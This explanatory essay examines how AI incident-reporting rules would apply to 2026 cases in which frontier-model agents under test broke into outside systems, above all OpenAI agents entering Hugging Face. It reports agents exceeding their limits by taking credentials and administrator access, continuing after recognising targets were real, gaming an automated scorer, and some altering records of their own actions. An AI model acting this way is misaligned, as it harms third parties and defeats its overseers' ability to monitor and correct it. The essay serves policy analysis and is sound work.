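# Incident-Reporting Rules for Frontier AI and How They Fare Against the Intrusions of 2026

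## The parts of an incident-reporting rule and what a test of one measures

An incident-reporting rule requires a company to tell an authority when one of its products has caused harm or, under some rules, has come close to causing it. In the United States, airlines, hospitals and makers of medical devices already work under such rules. The European Union, California and New York have adopted versions for artificial intelligence. The two American laws apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. California defines these as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The first serious cases for these laws came in 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with software tools and little human help) entered outside computers without permission. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company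 that hosts AI models, during a test.

Suppose, then, that a model breaks into another company's systems while its developer is testing it. Does the developer have to tell anyone?

As of September 2026, no United States federal law broadly required developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour that had not yet caused concrete harm, according to CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, a Reuters explainer. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material to investors, and all 50 states require notice when certain personal data leaks. A break-in during a test might meet neither condition. In October a White House working group, the Super Intelligence Force, declared that reporting is a national security duty and not voluntary. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays an Axios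 story at third hand, mentions no way of checking compliance and no penalty for failing to report.

*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a May 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes three activities that are easy to confuse. The Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Information sharing is a continuing exchange of threats and lessons among companies, researchers and governments, usually voluntary and often before anything has gone wrong. Incident reporting is a formal, one-way notice to a designated authority after a defined event. Incident response is containing the event and repairing the damage, which falls mainly to the developer's own staff. The distinction matters because companies will share less if taking part in a sharing forum can trigger a legal duty to report,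 and because receiving reports does not give an office the staff to act on them.

### One invented event and six parts of a rule

An invented case shows how the parts of a rule work. A developer is testing an unreleased model on computer-security tasks. On 1 March the model gets out of the test network and into the server of a firm that schedules hospital appointments, where it copies a file of passwords. No appointments are lost and nobody is hurt. An automated log records the connection that day. An engineer reads the log on 10 March, and on 20 March the developer determines that the intrusion came from its own model.

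The rule in force, also invented, requires a frontier developer whose model has entered an outside computer system without permission to notify a state office within 15 days of learning of it and describe what the model reached. A developer that fails to do so pays a fine. Under this rule the developer must report, but changing one part of the rule at a time gives quite different results.

**Duty-holder.** If the rule bound only companies that offer models to customers, nobody would have to report, because this model was unreleased. If it bound the owner of the invaded server, the scheduling firm would have to report an intruder it could not identify. Hugging Face was in that position. Weil recounts in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* that the company reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events without identifying the model behind them, and that OpenAI came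 forward five days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

**Trigger.** Replace "entered an outside computer system" with "caused death or bodily injury" and the duty disappears.

**Clock.** The moment a reporting period starts can matter more than its length. A 15-day period would end on 16 March if counted from the event, four days before the developer knew whose model it was. It would end on 25 March if counted from the engineer's reading of the log, and on 4 April if counted from the finding of 20 March. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) sets out the periods in two existing laws. California's SB 53 allows 15 days, or 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act allows two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for other serious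 incidents.

**Addressee.** The invented rule requires a report to a state office but doesn't require anyone to warn the scheduling firm, which may go on using the copied passwords. A duty to notify only the victim would solve that problem, but no authority would see whether the same thing was happening elsewhere.

An incident-reporting rule needs to specify what a report must contain. Otherwise, a useless one-line notice that "a security event occurred" would satisfy it. Sidhu and colleagues cite a list by Dixon and Frase that covers the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the surrounding context. Requiring this much detail can conflict with a short deadline. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a deadline which assumes a finished root-cause analysis will produce premature and unreliable reports. One remedy is a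 short first notice that the company may amend as its investigation proceeds. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) consider this approach suitable for severe incidents.

**Consequence of silence.** Without the fine, the developer still has a duty on paper, but breaking it costs nothing except perhaps reputation.

### Choosing a trigger

The trigger is the hardest part to draft, mainly because drafters must decide whether to require that harm has occurred. Wei and Heim distinguish four stages leading to harm. A hazard is a flaw in the system; a situation arises once the outside world is exposed to that flaw; a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not; and a harm event is one that did. In the invented case, the weak test network is the hazard, and running the model on it while an outside connection is possible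 creates the situation. Whether the break-in is a near miss or a harm event depends on whether copying passwords counts as harm, which the developer must decide if the rule doesn't define "harm".

The AI Act mostly waits for harm. Its "serious incident" is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. California's SB 53 mixes the approaches. Sidhu and colleagues give four limbs of its "critical safety incident":

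- unauthorised access to, alteration of or theft of a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), resulting in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

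The deception limb excludes deceptive behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit it. It is also the only limb that applies without confirmed harm, according to *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026).

Gomez and colleagues want more triggers of that kind. They argue that a developer may see its model help with a weapon, or see someone steal the weights, but never see the resulting injury because it happens outside the developer's systems. They would require a report before harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and its result. As a precedent, they cite the public health rule that a government must notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox. The Frontier Model Forum would leave most near misses to voluntary channels,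 arguing that overly broad definitions bury important reports under unimportant ones. Its members are the companies that would have to report, so this preference is unsurprising, but too many reports would be a real problem, and Wei and Heim, who have no such stake, also warn of it.

Severity is separate from whether harm has occurred. SB 53 sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Gomez and colleagues point out that a breach causing documented psychological harm among 10,000 users would fall below both figures. The AI Act's phrase "serious harm to a person's health" has the opposite defect, because developers have no agreed measure of seriousness. EU rules for computer failures at financial firms lie between these extremes, with several modest thresholds: more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients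 affected, more than 24 hours' duration, two or more member states, or a financial impact above €100,000. The same rules make firms add together incidents that share a root cause. Without such a provision, a model that entered the systems of 40 small companies might cause 40 incidents that each fall below the threshold and go unreported.

A trigger must also specify the stage of a model's life at which the duty begins. A rule confined to models on the market would miss the invented break-in and any models that a company uses only internally. The broadest recent definition comes from three US agencies: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards, and two security bodies, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Their "SI control incident" (SI stands for super intelligence), as reproduced in National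 Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, is an occurrence in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits or its means of oversight. The definition covers training and evaluation and does not require injury, so the invented break-in would very probably qualify. But the agencies' document is voluntary, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. A bill in Congress would create a binding duty with a similar reach. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* reports that developers would have seven days from discovery to report, among other things, a model's attempts to evade human oversight.

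### The wider design, and how many rules are complete

A reporting rule is usually part of a larger system that also determines how reports are handled. Wei and Heim studied nine safety-critical industries in the United States, including aviation, nuclear power, rail and healthcare, and derived seven dimensions on which such systems differ.

| Dimension | Options |
|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning about safety, or accountability for harm |
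| Who submits and who receives reports | Users, victims, third parties, companies, their employees, governments |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security |
| Level of risk materialisation | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm event |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory |
| Anonymity of the reporter | Open, confidential or anonymous |
| Action after the report | Information sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action |

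A reporting system's goal constrains much of the rest of its design. A system meant for learning needs candour, and people are less candid with an agency that can fine them. Wei and Heim found few systems that pursue both learning and accountability, and they suggest building a separate system for each. Their list of dimensions concerns institutions, so it doesn't include the reporting deadline.

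*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) does include the deadline in its framework, which treats a reporting duty as a chain of addressee, trigger, period (the deadline) and consequence. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues searched the primary legal texts of nineteen countries and the European Union for such duties. Of their 105 records on serious-incident reporting, 27 were operative provisions that impose or recommend some duty, and 78 were confirmed absences, meaning that a completed search had found nothing. One jurisdiction can account for several absences, so the count by jurisdiction is easier to interpret. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own, though EU law covers two of them, France and Germany.

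Nineteen of the 27 provisions state no consequence for failing to report. Only three state both a reporting period and a consequence: two from the EU, and a Brazilian resolution that covers generative AI in the courts. Among the jurisdictions studied, only the EU has a binding duty in force that requires companies that build models to report serious incidents. Even the AI Act's separate duty for the most capable general-purpose models fails the test, because it requires the provider to report "without undue delay" and gives no number of days. Schwab and colleagues conclude that no one can breach a duty that has no period. That is a little too strong, since a court could find a particular delay undue, but neither the company nor the regulator can know the deadline in advance.

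The study leaves out the United States and China and counts only duties triggered by serious harm, so its totals don't cover SB 53. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) used a different sample and reached a broadly similar result. It assessed 24 countries on public information up to 31 August 2026 and found relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses in fewer than 30% of them.

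### Events caught, missed and needlessly reported

A retrospective test applies a rule's text to a past event to determine whether a report would have been due. The result for a single event is yes, no or unclear, and a yes doesn't guarantee that the rule will cover later events. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, concludes that the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be.

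Testing a rule on a set of past events lets us count its errors. Suppose independent reviewers think that ten of 50 past events deserved a report. A broad rule covers 20 of the 50, including eight of the ten and 12 trivial events. It catches 80% of the events that mattered, and 40% of its reports are worth having. A narrower rule that also requires somebody to have suffered harm covers four events, three of them among the ten. It produces only one needless report but misses seven events that mattered. These figures are invented, but the trade-off is general. Which rule is better depends on how bad it is to miss an event compared with reading a trivial report, which the count doesn't measure. The reviewers also need a standard from outside the rule to decide which events deserved a report, and the choice of past events will affect the score.

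### Why a covered event may produce no report

A test of this kind measures what a rule covers. It doesn't show whether a report would have arrived, because that also depends on somebody noticing the event, connecting it to the right model, recognising that the rule applies and deciding to send the report. Gomez and colleagues describe the technical side of this as three layers: data about what happened, definitions of what counts, and the triggers themselves. A gap in a lower layer disables the ones above it, so even a well-drafted trigger does nothing if no one holds the data it depends on.

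Companies often fail to notice incidents. A fabricated tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026 went undetected for 72 days, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of faults in generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. A reporting clock that starts when the company learns of an event never starts if the company misses the event, which gives developers with poor monitoring an advantage over careful ones.

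Relying on reporting rules written for other purposes creates a different gap. Schwab and colleagues found that several countries route AI incidents through existing regimes for data protection, cybersecurity or financial crime. An AI failure that leaks no personal data, interrupts no service and involves no suspicious payment may not have to be reported, even where the regulator believes its rules cover AI.

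Companies can also interpret a rule in their own favour. Wei and Heim recount how American car makers, when requirements about safety defects were unclear, denied that defects existed or that they concerned safety. One of them later recalled vehicles for the disputed problem. In another example, some states exempted encrypted data from their breach-notification laws, and companies did not report thefts in which the intruder had also taken the encryption key. States that closed the loophole saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

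Fear of liability is one of the most common reasons companies and individuals give for not reporting incidents. Some firms also deliberately keep fewer records because a plaintiff could use them in court. An investigator may then find too little evidence to establish that a report was due.

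## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI agents

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. This is the best documented of the year's intrusions. Both companies published accounts, and researchers from two outside groups read the agents' own records. The evidence on what OpenAI knew and when is still limited, because nearly all of it comes from OpenAI.

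### From the first signs to the public statement

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack. OpenAI ran it without the filters that block dangerous requests in its products, to find the upper limit of the models' ability. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated computing environments with no direct internet connection.

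OpenAI's agents had been causing problems for weeks before the intrusion. In the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August, OpenAI reports that on 26 May agents in a separate research run found six Hugging Face user credentials exposed on the internet and used them to create a repository on the site. Around the same time, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and accessing the internet where OpenAI had prohibited it. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked out an internal software server, and the next day responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. The leaders handling the outage either did not know that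 the agents had been exchanging messages or did not understand the significance.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI concedes that some of them could have led to an earlier response. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting the May activity with the July intrusion, but a rule triggered by unauthorised use of an outside system might still have required a report in May, about six weeks before the intrusion that became public.

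By 8 July agents had regained internet access by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the internal server. The next day they took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open. On 10 July an agent found 14 more exposed Hugging Face credentials and shared them. Early on 11 July agents extracted passwords and keys from Hugging Face's production servers, and that afternoon they ran their own commands there. Within 13 hours they had gone from one server process to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July.

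Fortune (2026), drawing on Hugging Face's later timeline, dates the start of the attack to 9 July, while OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11 July. The earlier date probably reflects the preparations on the Modal customer's application. Drafters who count a deadline from "the event" would have to choose between the two dates.

Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system running on an unknown model. Hugging Face also reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

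Two days later, on 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about unusual use of credentials inside its research systems. Agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's clusters the same day. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the alert. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. It had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. This evidence established that the agents were OpenAI's, and OpenAI announced it on 21 July.

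In that announcement, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. This is true of the 19 July alert, but according to the technical report, nothing in the alert pointed to Hugging Face. OpenAI made the connection when it compared evidence with Hugging Face. If Hugging Face had detected nothing, OpenAI would still have had the stolen credentials to follow up, but it might not have been able to confirm the connection.

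OpenAI did send one notice quickly. On 6 July, a day after finding the compromised server, it told JFrog, which makes the server's software, about the flaw the agents had used. This followed the software industry's long-standing customs for reporting flaws to vendors. OpenAI did not yet know about the wider problem.

### The facts on which a reporting rule turns

An unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, both took part. The research model, which was trained to be highly persistent and used by a small number of OpenAI staff, carried out most of the intrusion. But GPT-5.6 agents also ran code on a Hugging Face server and copied some rows of a private dataset into a public one. A rule that covers only models on the market might therefore apply because of GPT-5.6, though OpenAI could argue that the version under test, with its filters off, was never on the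 market.

OpenAI changed its description of the unreleased model within a week. It first called it a "pre-release model", then stated on 28 July that it was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release. Hugging Face also revised its account. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the company replaced stronger language about the agents taking answer keys with a statement about apparent connections to the test. Dubach defends such corrections if they are dated, because readers can then see what each company knew at each point.

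The table sets out what the agents did to each party, as OpenAI, Hugging Face and Modal describe it.

| Party | What the agents did | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Ran code on 41 production server processes, took credentials, downloaded four private code repositories | Rebuilt machines and replaced credentials; no sign of tampering with public models or packages |
| Hugging Face's customers | Read private datasets and copied some of the contents | Five datasets accessed, plus technical records of search queries |
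| A customer of Modal | Took control of its application and attacked Hugging Face from there | Control of the customer's own container; Modal's platform not compromised |
| A user of "Organization 1", a storage service that OpenAI does not name | Used an exposed credential to store files and stolen credentials | No effect found beyond the account |
| OpenAI | Gained administrator access to a research cluster | No effect on customer data or products |

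The count of five datasets comes from Hugging Face's later account, which *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces. That count makes the intrusion sound smaller than OpenAI's technical report does. The agents also collected database passwords, tokens for the company's messaging system and dozens of keys to third-party services, and they placed some private data in public repositories. How much of this counts as harm depends on whether a rule measures the data an intruder could have reached or the data the intruder is known to have read.

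A rule that refers only to "the victim" is hard to apply to Modal. Its chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters that a customer had published an endpoint through which anyone on the internet could run code (quoted in Willison, 2026). Modal's own systems were not breached. The injured party was Modal's customer, but Hugging Face contacted Modal to get the agents shut out. OpenAI also said that the agents had entered four accounts on four other services as part of the incident, two of them only to read, and a few more in other tests. It said it was notifying the service owners directly, but no public authority would learn of these smaller entries from such notices.

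Neither OpenAI's technical report nor Hugging Face's disclosure mentions anyone being physically hurt, and neither gives a figure for the financial loss. Hugging Face certainly incurred costs, since it hired outside forensic specialists, rebuilt machines, replaced credentials and had staff working around the clock. Without a published sum, nobody outside the companies can compare the loss with a monetary threshold. The known costs seem very unlikely to come near California's $1 billion, but it is less clear whether they would reach the lower thresholds in the EU's rules for financial firms.

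### What METR and Redwood Research examined

OpenAI invited two AI safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared the same day as OpenAI's technical report. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits.

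The investigators worked from a copy of the improvised message board on OpenAI's internal server, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and from about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript contained one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. To check how complete the transcripts were, they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in the transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

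OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them used the board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. The investigators found that agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined anyway because it seemed useful to the group.

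OpenAI said in July that the models were after the test's solutions, but METR gives a different motive. Each ExploitGym task ends with a "flag", a piece of text that proves the attack worked. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by the Redwood investigator, reports that within four hours agents had found a universal way to cheat. They could work out the flags, but they had read the paper describing the test and inferred that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. METR concluded that the agents went into Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked.

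OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post accompanying the technical report, acknowledges that the intrusion did not improve the agents' scores. The technical report nevertheless describes the intrusion as an attempt to find or steal solutions. A company required to state a cause within days could therefore have given, in good faith, an explanation that outside investigators would doubt a month later.

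The investigators also looked for concealment and found that at least 20% of the agents in their set showed an interest in altering the record of their own actions. About 7% did so at least once, by making one command appear in the transcript while another ran. All the cases they found were small tests, and the agents' reasoning in each concerned the automated scorer, not human readers. This may matter under the deception provision of California's law, because someone applying it would have to decide whether fooling a test's scorer amounts to deceiving the developer who runs the test.

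The transcripts were so long that the investigators delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. METR reports that these agents made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. It noticed no instance of them misleading the investigators but could not rule it out. The large counts are probably sound, since they rest on simple features of the records. I put less weight on the detailed descriptions of what the attacking agents were trying to do.

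OpenAI also limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later takeover of OpenAI's own cluster, the extent of the security breach, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its internal investigation. The investigators could not run the unreleased model. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR states that nothing important to its conclusions was removed, except where its report notes otherwise. The investigators did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not verify it. They also say that they were aware they might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected judgement calls in drafting, but they stand by their conclusions.

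The reporting clock therefore depends on evidence that no outsider has publicly checked. METR can support the claim that the agents attacked Hugging Face on 11 July. It cannot say whether anyone at OpenAI had grounds to suspect the attack before 20 July, or whether the team that saw disallowed internet access in May passed the information on. Hugging Face can confirm when OpenAI contacted it, but not what OpenAI knew beforehand.

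### Loss of control, or a badly contained test

People who accept the same chronology disagree about what kind of event it was. In its August post, OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says the agents took "dangerous actions that no human directed". On this view, the agents escaped their developer's control. The competing view is that OpenAI built a system to attack computers, removed its restraints, gave it a task and failed to contain it. OpenAI's July statement partly supports this view, because it describes the models as "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal.

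SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, written while OpenAI was still investigating, stresses that the company had deliberately turned the guardrails off. The Center, which tracks computer attacks, also warned that such disclosures also advertise a model's power, and advised treating the account as marketing until someone corroborated it. Hugging Face had already corroborated part of the account by reporting the intrusion before anyone knew whose model was responsible. METR's work later added more on the agents' conduct, and the point about the guardrails remains valid.

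Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's technical review, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was behaving somewhat cautiously. Schneier, a security technologist, compares the case with the Morris worm, a 1988 program that was also an experiment that got loose. He asks why nobody is charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking statute. His comparison places responsibility on the people who ran the experiment. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, sees no malice on their part.

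The phrase "pursuing its assigned task" only partly fits the evidence. The instructions told each agent to use one particular weakness and warned that any other method would fail. The agents sought a passing score by means that the instructions ruled out, and many had stopped working on their own task altogether. However, the task was often hopeless. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems, and those problems made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI also found afterwards that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran them with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. The figure is the company's own, but it suggests that the design of the test strongly influenced how the agents behaved.

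Much of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "control". If control means that a developer's models stay within their instructions, OpenAI had lost it by 8 July at the latest. If it means being able to stop the models, it is less clear whether OpenAI lost it. Staff began shutting down the runs the same day they understood that something was wrong, and OpenAI's report describes no attempt by the agents to resist. But for eleven days before that, nobody had stopped the models because nobody knew there was a reason to.

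A legal definition has to settle this or avoid it. If a future intrusion injured someone, California's "loss of control" clause could apply, but the developer could call the event a containment failure and argue that it had only misconfigured a test, not lost control of the model. The authority would then have to argue about the nature of the event before it could ask for a report. The US agencies' definition of a control incident largely avoids this problem because it depends on what the agents did without instruction, and the Hugging Face case meets that test under either description. A trigger based on unauthorised entry into someone else's system would be simpler still, because OpenAI and Hugging Face agree that the entry took place.

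## Other unauthorised actions by frontier models disclosed in 2026

Hugging Face's discovery of the July intrusion led other companies to look for and find more cases. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI identified its own agents as the intruders, Anthropic began searching the records of its security tests. It found intrusions into three organisations, all by models using a test environment built by a contractor, Irregular. Irregular then told its other customers, and by 18 September OpenAI, Meta and Google had each confirmed a similar case. Separately, the UK's AI Security Institute caught models acting outside the limits of one of its tests, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had filed visa applications and a false murder tip.

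As far as the published accounts show, all of these actions happened during training or testing, and none involved a customer using a finished product.

### Anthropic's models in three organisations

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Six runs ended in real intrusions, four of them into the same company. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, which involve breaking into a simulated network and retrieving a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

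The harm varied considerably between organisations. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from the first organisation and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data, which Anthropic considers the most serious result. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model took that company's credentials and used them to go further into its infrastructure. The third, an internal research model, scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application.

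The security company, which was never a target, ran the package because it routinely downloads and scans new ones. As in Modal's case, "the victim" is hard to identify. Anthropic told the security company and the PyPI team, but did not say in its post whether it had notified the owners of the other 14 systems.

The models also reacted differently to signs that the targets were real. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that they were real and carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility early but reasoned that they were not. The research model stopped once it concluded that it had entered a real system. Anthropic finds the pattern hopeful but warns against concluding much from three cases that were not designed as a comparison. It classes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning the models' tendency to act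 as their developer intends. This raises the same dispute as the OpenAI case, over whether the developer lost control of its models or merely contained them badly, but in a weaker form because these models did not have to break out of anything.

Anthropic found all three incidents on 24 July, sent notices on Monday 27 July and published on 30 July. The earliest intrusion dates from April, so at least 12 weeks passed before anyone knew of it. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed anything, and it was still trying to reach the third when it published. PyPI's security systems had removed the malicious package automatically, but Anthropic learned of the intrusion only from its own transcripts.

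### One evaluator and four developers

Irregular tests unreleased models for several of the largest developers. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces most of the problems to one scenario, in which a model plays a malicious employee trying to reach a company's database. Irregular's engineers invented a name for the company and checked that no real firm used it, but they missed a little-known domain belonging to a real company. Because the test machines had internet access, models in a handful of runs targeted the real company instead of the simulated one.

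OpenAI (2026) reports that Irregular told it on 29 July that a model had broken into a real website in this way, and had found and used credentials to operate the site. Irregular had identified no effect beyond the site's own data, but its audit was continuing when OpenAI published on 4 August. Meta's case is the least documented. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Meta said that one of its models was supposed to attack a fictitious company but broke into a real one whose website used the same name. Meta blamed Irregular for letting the model onto the internet. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) covered the case on 7 August, but neither report gives the date of the intrusion or describes any damage.

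In May, some time before the incident was disclosed, Google's Gemini models got into the systems of three companies while being tested at Irregular. One company had the same name as the test's fictional target. The models found login details for the other two in public repositories, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. Google says the model stopped each time it recognised that a system was real, and Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, adds that it reportedly retrieved no information. Google has not named the companies or the version of Gemini.

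Google at first decided against telling the public. According to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*, it reasoned that the intrusions had caused no damage and compared them to a bug bounty exercise, in which outside researchers look for security flaws and report them to the owner. The comparison is generous to Google, because companies that run bug bounties invite the researchers and these three had invited nobody. Google confirmed the intrusions on 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported them, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. It said it had informed the three companies and federal authorities, but the reports give no date for this.

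Published accounts disagree on how long Google took to tell the public because they count from different dates. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) puts the delay at nearly two months, while a TechRadar column by an executive at a security vendor puts it at roughly four. Google says that Irregular informed it in late July, and Irregular says that it notified all the affected developers then, as quoted in TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*. From then to 18 September is seven or eight weeks, and from the intrusions in May it is about four months. "Nearly two months" is therefore the right figure for how long Google knew and did not publish, while the longer figure includes the weeks before Google was told. Both companies gave these dates to reporters after the story had broken, so the dates are not independent records.

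TechRadar suggests that the Gemini intrusions may have been the first of the year's escapes. Anthropic's began in April, which is earlier.

The number of incidents at Irregular is hard to determine. The company insists that every disclosure after Anthropic's concerns the same underlying issue, from a single scenario, and is not materially separate. Its customers' accounts don't quite match this. Anthropic states that each of its three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. Irregular mentions one instance of a model straying to a second site with a similar name, whereas Google describes two further companies. A common cause also matters little to a company whose systems were entered. Adding up the developers' figures would probably count some victims more than once, however, because Irregular says that different models attacked the same real domain.

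Only Irregular could see that repetition across developers. Each developer could see its own model enter a company's systems once or a few times, and might reasonably have thought it an isolated lapse. If only developers had to report incidents, authorities would learn what Irregular knew only through its customers, and how quickly would depend on their contracts with it. Sharing a supplier also has an advantage, because Irregular could warn every developer within days of hearing from one.

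Irregular attributes the late discovery to the nature of its work. The intrusions occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and the logs of a hacking test are full of attacks that are part of the test. This reasonably explains why monitoring is difficult, but it is a weaker excuse for the open connection, which someone could have tested before the first run.

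### A government institute as the tester

In 122 runs at its own laboratory, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models from several developers, counted 19 actions it had not authorised. OpenAI reports that two of them involved its GPT-5.6 Sol and that the rest came from another developer's models, which it doesn't name.

In this case, AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It told them which simulated networks they could attack and named several systems as out of bounds, but it did not explain how they were allowed to use the open internet. AISI lists this omission as a possible contributing cause. Whether the agents exceeded their authority therefore depends partly on a boundary that the testers had in mind but had not written down. Anyone applying a rule about "unauthorised" or "uninstructed"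 actions would have to decide whether such a boundary counts.

In its first action, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public view, and it opened accounts with outside service providers. In its second, it made a server holding attack code reachable from the public internet. The setup did not work, and OpenAI says there is no evidence that any outside system contacted the server. In another of the institute's incidents, a human administrator declined to approve an agent's proposed code, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. These are mostly near misses. The token incident is more unusual because it connects the conduct of two companies' models, and neither company could have discovered that connection from its own records.

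The evaluation started on 25 July. On 28 July AISI's security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. AISI told OpenAI six days later, on 3 August, and OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly the next day. Reporting rules assume that the developer learns of an incident first, but here a government body knew before the developer did. AISI also detected the activity faster than anyone did in the year's other cases, although it had the advantage of running the test and watching the machines.

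### The Medicare statistics portal

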